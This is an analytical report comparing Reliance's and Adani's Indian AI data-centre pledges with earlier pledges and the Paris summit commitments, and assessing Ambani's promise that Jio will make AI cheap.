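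Ambani said that building all this had been "harder and more complex than any roadmap could fully anticipate". He added that the foundation was now in place and that clean energy would contribute meaningfully to Reliance's results from FY27.

The battery factory may have been delayed again since then. In October, Reliance expected to open the battery-pack factory and start making cells during 2027. That could still meet June's promise if Ambani meant the financial year, which ends in March 2027, but it would leave Reliance only the first three months of the year.

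It is less clear how much of the Rs 75,000 crore Reliance has spent. The Economist's figure of around $10 billion for its clean energy commitments is close to the original plan, but a company can commit money years before spending it. The three-year programme was unfinished after five years, and Reliance had meanwhile expanded it by raising the planned battery capacity. If the AI programme took twice as long as announced, it would end around 2040.

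Jio's phone network is a much more encouraging precedent. Ten years after its launch, it had more than 268 million 5G customers, 77 million of whom had joined in the previous year. It carried 241 exabytes (241 billion gigabytes) of data in FY26, 31% more than the year before. Reliance built the network from almost nothing while competing with established rivals for the same customers.

Building an AI data centre is more like building Jio's network than building a battery factory. Reliance can buy GPUs and cooling systems from specialists and install them, as Jio did with radio equipment, whereas making solar cells and batteries required it to learn difficult manufacturing processes. This is a good reason to expect shorter delays for the data centres at Jamnagar, but the solar farm and batteries that are supposed to power them still depend on the factories that are running late.

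At the pace of its telecoms spending on Jio, Reliance would invest only about $35 billion in seven years, a third of the Rs 10 lakh crore it pledged for AI. Jio could fill its network by selling cheap data to households, but a data centre of several gigawatts needs large tenants or a great many customers willing to pay for AI.

### Adani's earlier $100 billion

In September 2022, Gautam Adani told a business conference in Singapore that his group would invest more than $100 billion over the next decade (Adani, 2022, *Gautam Adani’s speech at the Forbes Global CEO Conference*). He set aside 70% of the money for energy and described a $70 billion commitment to producing hydrogen with renewable power.

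The energy plan included 45 GW of new wind and solar capacity, on top of an existing 20 GW portfolio. It also included three factories, able to make 10 GW of solar panels, 10 GW of wind turbines and 5 GW of electrolysers a year. Adani expected the whole project to produce 3 million tonnes of hydrogen. Reuters also described the $100 billion investment as mostly in energy.

Adani's best-documented progress is at the Khavda renewable energy site, where more than 10 GW was running by February 2026. If all of that counts towards the promised 45 GW, the group had built a little over a fifth of the promised capacity in about a third of the time. The share could be lower, because some of Khavda may have belonged to the 20 GW portfolio Adani already had in 2022, or higher, if the group has built qualifying projects elsewhere.

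Spending is harder to check than gigawatts because the group has many companies and joint ventures. A large total might include ports, cement works and airports that have little to do with the energy plan.

In the 2022 pledge, Adani also said the group would build "green data centers" and connect them through undersea cables landing at its ports. The group made much the same case in 2026. He gave no budget for the data centres in 2022, but the 70% for energy left about $30 billion for them and all the group's other businesses.

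The Adani Group's new pledge is much bigger than its old data centre plan, but some of the money may also count towards its 2022 pledge. The 2022 pledge runs to September 2032 and the new one to 2035. If the group spends at an even pace, it will have spent about $67 billion of the new pledge by September 2032. That could cover two-thirds of the 2022 total, though it would not meet the promise to spend 70% on energy.

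The separate $55 billion that Adani promised for renewable energy in 2026 could also be part of its earlier $70 billion energy pledge. If none of the plans overlap, Adani has promised $255 billion since 2022. If they overlap as much as possible, the total is about $170 billion, with $100 billion for data centres and $70 billion for energy.

On a favourable reading, Adani has followed the same strategy for years and has now found customers for the data centre part of it. A sceptic would say the group made its largest promises about whatever was fashionable at the time, first hydrogen and then AI. Its current plan could change just as much before 2035.

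### What followed the €109 billion in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 is the closest foreign comparison, because companies made similar pledges there a year earlier. President Macron described the €109 billion of private investment as confirmed, according to his speech on Vie publique. The largest part was €50 billion from the Emirati investment fund MGX for an AI campus. Managers also lists €6 billion from Amazon, and reports that €15 billion of Brookfield's money was for data centres.

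Some of the money was not new. The French telecom operator Iliad used the summit to publicise €3 billion of AI investment, but *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* (Lennighan, 2025) pointed out that these plans were already under way.

At least one large project has since failed. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that Fluidstack, a cloud computing start-up, pledged €10 billion for a supercomputing site in France in 2025 and later abandoned the project. If that pledge was part of the €109 billion, the total fell by 9% in under 18 months.

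The largest project is still going ahead. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia are backing the €50 billion campus, which will be at Fouju, a village of about 650 people outside Paris. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes a protest picnic of about 100 people and local worries about pollution from the campus's 613 backup generators.

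Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, puts the start of construction in September 2026, 19 months after the summit, and the opening of the first three data centres in early 2028. Public consultation ran in several rounds from July 2025 and ended with a formal public inquiry, which closed on 30 May 2026. In January 2026 the company developing the campus signed a fast-track grid connection contract, the first of its kind for the grid operator, RTE (2026). It obtained environmental permits in July and a building permit on 28 August.

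Mistral became the first customer in June 2026, securing up to 200 MW of the capacity. That month, the engineering group Eiffage won a contract worth more than €120 million for the main substation and other shared works, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). The contract commits money to a necessary part of the project, but only about 0.2% of €50 billion. As at other AI sites, most of the money will have to go on servers.

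The same partners decided to expand before construction began. Gulf Today (2026) reported in June that they planned to develop up to 3 GW across France and would soon choose a second site, which would double their initial investment. Japan's SoftBank had just promised up to €75 billion for 5 GW of French data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that this was the largest part of the €93 billion companies pledged at Choose France, another investment summit. Energy Connects questioned whether SoftBank could raise the money for all its AI commitments.

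France has also published better follow-up figures than India. On 30 January 2026, its Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique reported in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) that developers had secured 26 of 63 suitable sites. Of the 13 developers that had announced projects in Paris or at Choose France events, more than 75% had secured a site or were securing one. Developers wanted 28.6 GW of power in total, but had both a site and a grid connection commitment for only 5.8 GW, or 20%.

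The 75% and the 20% measure different things. A developer can count toward the 75% while still negotiating for a single site, even if its pledge would require several. As in Gujarat, the rate based on the number of projects is much higher than the rate based on their size.

According to the Assemblée nationale, an established operator gave a more favourable account at a French parliamentary hearing, saying it had kept the commitments it made at Choose France in May 2025, often ahead of schedule. The company had been investing in French data centres since 1999 and planned to spend another €5.2 billion by 2030. It was expanding a business it already understood, and its pledge was about a tenth the size of the one for the Fouju campus.

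India's projects compare well with the French ones at the same age. Ten months after the Paris summit, the French project at Fouju had no building permit or grid contract. By the same point after the New Delhi summit, Reliance was finishing its first 44 MW and had leased 168 MW to Meta, and work had begun on Google's hub at Visakhapatnam. However, both Indian sites had a head start, because Reliance had started construction before the summit and Google had announced its project four months before it.

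### How much of the pledges to expect

In Gujarat, small projects were more likely to be completed than large ones, and the large ones lowered the share of pledged money that was invested. This weakens the usual objection to comparing Reliance and Adani with state summits, which is that many of the investors who sign MoUs there are small or weak. However, some of the companies behind the large pledges may have had neither the cash nor the experience to keep them, while Reliance and Adani have both.

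State MoUs are also easier to abandon without cancelling a project. A company choosing between three states can sign an MoU with each and build in only one, so two of the three MoUs will fail even if it invests everything it intended. Reliance and Adani made their pledges to India as a whole, so moving a data centre from Gujarat to Andhra Pradesh would not reduce their totals.

A higher rate may be more realistic for firm corporate plans. Zip News' *India Investment Pledges Scorecard* cites a 2017 study by the economist Abigail Hornstein in the China Economic Review, which found that firms fulfilled an average of 59% of their investment pledges within two years. Zip News cautions that this figure applies to commitments with contracted amounts. The figure is therefore a better guide to Reliance's lease with Meta than to the full Rs 10 lakh crore.

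Precedents suggest a wide range of possible spending by Reliance. If it carried out 10% to 20% of its pledge, as investors at many state summits have, it would spend $11 billion to $22 billion. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $12 billion to $15 billion falls within that range. Spending at the pace it did on Jio would bring the total to $35 billion. If Reliance carries out the whole pledge but takes twice as long as planned, as it has with its clean energy factories, it will have spent about $55 billion by early 2033. Jio is probably the best guide, because it shows what Reliance could manage when it gave priority to one new business for a decade.

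Adani's investment is harder to estimate because its customers will largely set the pace. Its progress at Khavda has been about two-thirds as fast as a steady schedule for meeting the 45 GW promise would require. The same pace relative to its data centre pledge would mean about $65 billion of investment by 2035. But data centres depend on a few very large tenants, while Adani can sell solar power to many buyers through the national grid. Even $65 billion will be too high unless Microsoft or another hyperscaler signs for capacity on the scale of Google's campus.

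## The promise of cheaper AI through Jio

Ambani promised at the summit to "reduce the cost of intelligence as dramatically as we did the cost of data". The price of mobile data in India fell by about 95% between 2015 and 2018. AI prices worldwide are already falling faster than that, so AI will probably become that much cheaper even if Reliance builds very little.

### How Jio made data cheap

In 2015, the last full year before Jio's launch, Indians paid an average of Rs 226 for a gigabyte of mobile data. In 2018 they paid Rs 11.78, according to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's (TRAI) *Wireless Data Service Report* (2019). The more recent TRAI figures in the table are from Times of Oman's *Wireless data use jumps 25% in FY26* (2026) and Prokerala's *India's internet subscriber base rises to 1.11 billion in June quarter* (2026).

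| Period | Price per GB, Rs | Monthly use per data user, GB | Monthly data revenue per data user, Rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 269 | 0.27 | 71 |
| 2015 | 226 | 0.41 | 90 |
| 2016 | 76 | 1.14 | 89 |
| 2017 | 19 | 4.11 | 80 |
| 2018 | 12 | 7.60 | 90 |
| FY25 | 8.97 | 21.53 | 193 |
| FY26 | 8.02 | 25.51 | 205 |
| April to June 2026 | 7.13 | 28.39 | 202 |

The last three revenue figures are price multiplied by use. They may overstate the increase since 2018, because operators now sell calls and data together and may count some revenue as data revenue that they once counted as call revenue.

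Mobile data prices were already falling before Jio, by 16% in 2015. At that pace, a gigabyte would still have cost about Rs 134 in 2018, so something clearly changed in 2016.

Jio launched that September with free calls and data, and later extended the free period to the end of March 2017. Average data use rose from 236 MB a month in July–September 2016 to 1,006 MB in January–March 2017, according to rtn.asia's *TRAI*. Jio had also built a new network that used only 4G, which carries far more data than 3G over the same radio spectrum. It sent phone calls over that network as data and had no older equipment to maintain. Reliance paid for all this while Jio earned almost nothing.

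The most dramatic figure from this period is misleading. rtn.asia reported that the price per gigabyte fell from Rs 164 to Rs 19 in one quarter at the start of 2017. TRAI calculates the price by dividing the industry's data revenue by the amount of data people use. Indians used about 2.9 billion GB in the last quarter of 2016, which at Rs 164 per GB would have cost Rs 48,000 crore, more than the operators' data revenue for the whole year. The Rs 164 figure must therefore exclude most of Jio's free traffic, while the Rs 19 figure apparently includes it.

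The price of data did fall, though. Data use kept growing after Jio began charging in April 2017, by 25% in the first paid quarter and another 28% in the next. By 2018 the free launch offers had ended, and the average price was even lower.

The average data user still spent Rs 90 a month in 2018, the same as in 2015, but got about 18 times as much data.

### Rivals, and prices since

Jio's competitors had to match its prices. In 2017, mobile data traffic in India more than quadrupled, but the industry's data revenue rose by only 11%. Aircel and Reliance Communications, a separate company run by Ambani's brother Anil, went into insolvency. Vodafone's Indian business merged with Idea, and Telenor and Tata passed their mobile customers to Airtel. Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea are the only private operators left.

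Since 2018, the price per gigabyte has fallen much more slowly, by an average of about 6% a year. It was Rs 7.51 in the first three months of 2026, according to TRAI (2026), and Rs 7.13 in the next three.

Average monthly revenue per mobile user rose 3.6% in FY26, to Rs 180.73. Business Standard's *Jio listing in spotlight as telecom players weigh tariff increases* (2026) attributes the increase to customers moving to more expensive plans while headline prices barely changed.

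Headline prices will probably rise soon too. In August, Jio offered a membership, Jio Prime, that protects customers from tariff changes until September 2027, which analysts took as a sign of a coming increase, according to Business Standard's *Jio's tariff plan changes may signal imminent price hikes* (2026). Business Today's *If Jio, Airtel and Vi raise tariffs 20%* (2026) cited forecasts of 16% to 20%, which would raise the price of Jio's Rs 349 plan to between Rs 405 and Rs 419. The Sentinel's *Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea May Raise Recharge Tariffs* (2026) gives a more recent forecast of 12% to 15% in 2027.

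AI could easily follow the same pattern, with each answer getting cheaper while customers pay more per month. Ambani seems to expect this. In the June speech where he promised shareholders affordable AI, he also said that "AI-bundled services" and other extras would significantly increase Jio's revenue per user, according to the text in FinTech BizNews.

### What "the cost of intelligence" could mean

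"Intelligence" has no unit as clear as the gigabyte, so Ambani could have meant the price of a subscription, a model's output, or an hour of GPU rental. He gave no figure for any of them in February or June.

Jio values 18 months of Google AI Pro, a subscription to Google's stronger Gemini models with extra storage, at Rs 35,100. That is Rs 1,950 a month, more than ten times what the average Indian mobile user pays for calls and data. OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at Rs 399 a month, which is still about twice the average phone bill.

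Businesses that build AI into their own products usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The big American model companies generally set these prices in dollars for the whole world, so an Indian start-up pays about the same as one in California. But buyers care about the cost of a good answer, which has fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent, or under 4 paise, less than 18 months later.

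Per-token pricing makes the same answer cost more in Hindi or Tamil than in English, because models usually break text in those languages into more tokens, although newer models have narrowed the gap. Ambani says Jio is building AI "natively in Indian languages". If that produces a model that needs fewer tokens, Reliance could make AI cheaper for Indians, even on rented computers, in a way that foreign companies have less reason to attempt.

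GPU rent matters most to start-ups and universities that train or run their own models. The IndiaAI Mission subsidises up to 40% of the rent for approved users, and the government says they pay an average of about Rs 65 per GPU-hour. If that average reflects the full subsidy, the unsubsidised price was about Rs 108.

New chips cost more per hour. Dividing Epoch's yearly cost for a gigawatt by the number of Blackwell GPUs that Bernstein's figures imply gives about $20,000 a year per GPU, or nearly Rs 220 an hour if customers rent it day and night. This estimate is rough because it combines figures made for different purposes and leaves out profit.

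By Reliance's own conversion, however, each of its new chips does the inference work of about four H100s. That puts the cost at about Rs 55 an hour per H100-equivalent, less than the government's subsidised average. Most of that saving would come from Nvidia's newer design, and a buyer in Singapore or Texas would get it too.

### What Jio has delivered so far

Jio's main offering to its customers has been free Google AI Pro. The offer began in October 2025 for some customers on unlimited 5G plans and later became much wider. By July 2026, Jio included a free Google AI subscription even with a plan that has no 5G, according to Punjabi Jagran's *Jio ਦਾ ਧਮਾਕਾ* (2026). Punjabi Jagran's *Jio ਦਾ ਧਮਾਕੇਦਾਰ 36 ਦਿਨਾਂ ਵਾਲਾ ਪਲਾਨ* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a 36-day plan priced at Rs 450 still included 18 months of the service with 5,000 GB of storage.

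Ambani told shareholders that hundreds of millions of Jio users could already get the service free. He did not say how many had signed up or whether Jio pays Google for them.

The Rs 35,100 value is a poor guide to what the offer costs. If all 268 million of Jio's 5G customers accepted, the subscriptions would be worth Rs 9.4 lakh crore at that price, almost as much as Reliance's pledge. The actual cost is the computing that people use, plus the revenue from subscriptions Google would otherwise have sold. Very few Indians would have paid Rs 1,950 a month. Google probably bears most of the cost, but it gains users who may pay later and it owns shares in Jio.

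The first free subscriptions will run out in spring 2027. Some customers will then have to decide whether to pay, and their decisions will be the first real evidence of what AI is worth to them. Jio's launch in 2016 is encouraging because people kept using data when the free period ended. But most of them could afford the paid data plans, whereas most can't afford Rs 1,950 a month for the AI subscription. Jio or Google will have to introduce a much cheaper plan or extend the free offer.

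Jio appears not to have launched a paid AI plan of its own by early December 2026. It's also unclear how many of its AI services in Indian languages customers can use today. In February, Ambani described a teaching assistant called JioShikshak as already working in 22 languages. By June, the speeches featured a differently named set of services for education, health and farming, and Outlook Business reported that Akash Ambani said Reliance "is building" AI services in 22 languages. Reliance also showed an assistant that joins a phone call when someone says "Hey Jio", and promised it to more than 500 million customers later in the year.

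When Jio customers use Gemini through Google AI Pro, they are using Google's model on Google's computers, not Reliance's data centres. In February, Ambani said that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence", but so far Jio has made AI cheaper by passing on an American company's service.

### Whether AI would have become cheaper anyway

In June, Ambani set a deadline for the promise, saying Reliance Intelligence would make AI "dramatically more affordable for every Indian by the end of this decade". He again mentioned what Jio had done for data, but no longer said that the price of AI would fall as much as the price of data had.

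The date makes the promise very easy to keep. Epoch found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year worldwide. At that rate, the cost would fall 19-fold, as Indian data prices did from 2015 to 2018, in about 14 months. Counting from the summit, that would be April 2027, around the time Reliance expects to finish its first 44 MW. From June 2026 to the end of 2029, the cost would fall nearly 8,000-fold, although such a rate may well not last.

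Indians could also get free AI without Reliance. In July 2025, Airtel gave its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service, and in November OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year for people who signed up in India. Competition for Indian users explains these offers better than data centres do.

Reliance has much less of a local mark-up to undercut in AI than it had in mobile data. Mobile data couldn't be imported. A customer in Pune needed a tower in Pune, so Indian operators could charge high prices until another company built a better network. AI can be supplied from almost anywhere through undersea cables, and foreign companies already compete to sell it in India at world prices.

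Reliance's costs also limit how far it can cut prices. It pays about as much for chips as anyone else, but cheap Indian buildings and electricity might let it produce AI computing for a fifth less than an American company. That would be a real advantage in a competitive market, but far smaller than a 95% saving.

Reliance could cut prices further by selling at a loss, as Jio did, but that would be harder to sustain with AI. Once a phone network is running, an extra gigabyte costs almost nothing until the network gets crowded. Each AI answer, however, uses chip time that could have served someone else, so a free service costs more to run as more people use it.

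The investment could be said to have lowered prices only if Indian prices fell below world prices without a subsidy. The fairest comparison would be the price per token of the same open model, such as Meta's Llama, because any company with GPUs can run it and many sell access to it. GPU rental prices would also work if the chip and contract length were the same. The comparison should also cover other sellers in India, since Reliance might force Google or Microsoft to charge less there even if few of their customers switched to it.

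Free launch offers and the IndiaAI Mission's rates would not count, because someone else is paying part of the cost. A gap that opened before Reliance had much capacity running would also be weak evidence, so in practice nobody can run this test before 2027.

### Owning the computers or renting them

Most Indian companies will rent their computing whatever Reliance does. A start-up in Bengaluru, for example, can rent from Google or Reliance but is very unlikely to build a data centre. Ambani's argument for owning computing is therefore, in practice, an argument for renting it from an Indian company.

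His best reason is security of supply. In June, he called for "AI self-sufficiency" as a national mission alongside energy, where India depends on imports for over 70% of its needs. A foreign company can cut off a rented service within a day because of a dispute, an order from its government or a shortage in which it serves itself first. Reliance's chips are also American, and the US government can restrict their export. Owning them doesn't end India's dependence, but it makes a sudden cutoff much less damaging, because chips already installed in Jamnagar would keep running for years after a ban and give India time to find alternatives.

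Cost is a weaker reason. A renter pays the owner's profit margin, so a company that keeps its GPUs busy should save money by buying them. The saving disappears if the chips sit idle. A new GPU that costs Rs 220 an hour at full use costs Rs 440 per hour of use if it runs half the time, while a renter pays only for the hours it needs.

Indian demand may not yet be enough to use several gigawatts of computing capacity. The 9.3 million GPU-hours that Vaishnaw reported in July would occupy the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs for only about ten days. The mission may have received many of those chips recently, and the figure may leave out some large users. Even so, it casts doubt on the idea that scarce computing is the main constraint on Indian AI, at least for those who qualify for the subsidised rate.

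Falling prices also favour renting, because a renter can move to better chips every year while an owner is left with old ones. This advantage is limited, because much of the 13-fold yearly fall probably comes from better models, which an owner can run on the chips it already has. Chips lose value more slowly than the price of an answer falls, but Reliance would still bear that loss on every GPU it buys.

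The exchange rate, however, favors owning chips over renting foreign computing. Foreign computing is generally priced in dollars, so it gets more expensive for Indians when the rupee weakens. An owner also pays for chips in dollars, but only once, and then knows the cost for several years.

Banks, hospitals and government departments may also want their data to stay in India. They can rent from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run data centres there, but American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, so an Indian owner gives better protection. These users need only a small part of several gigawatts, and they will need to find room at Jamnagar, where Reliance has leased Meta most of its firmly planned capacity.
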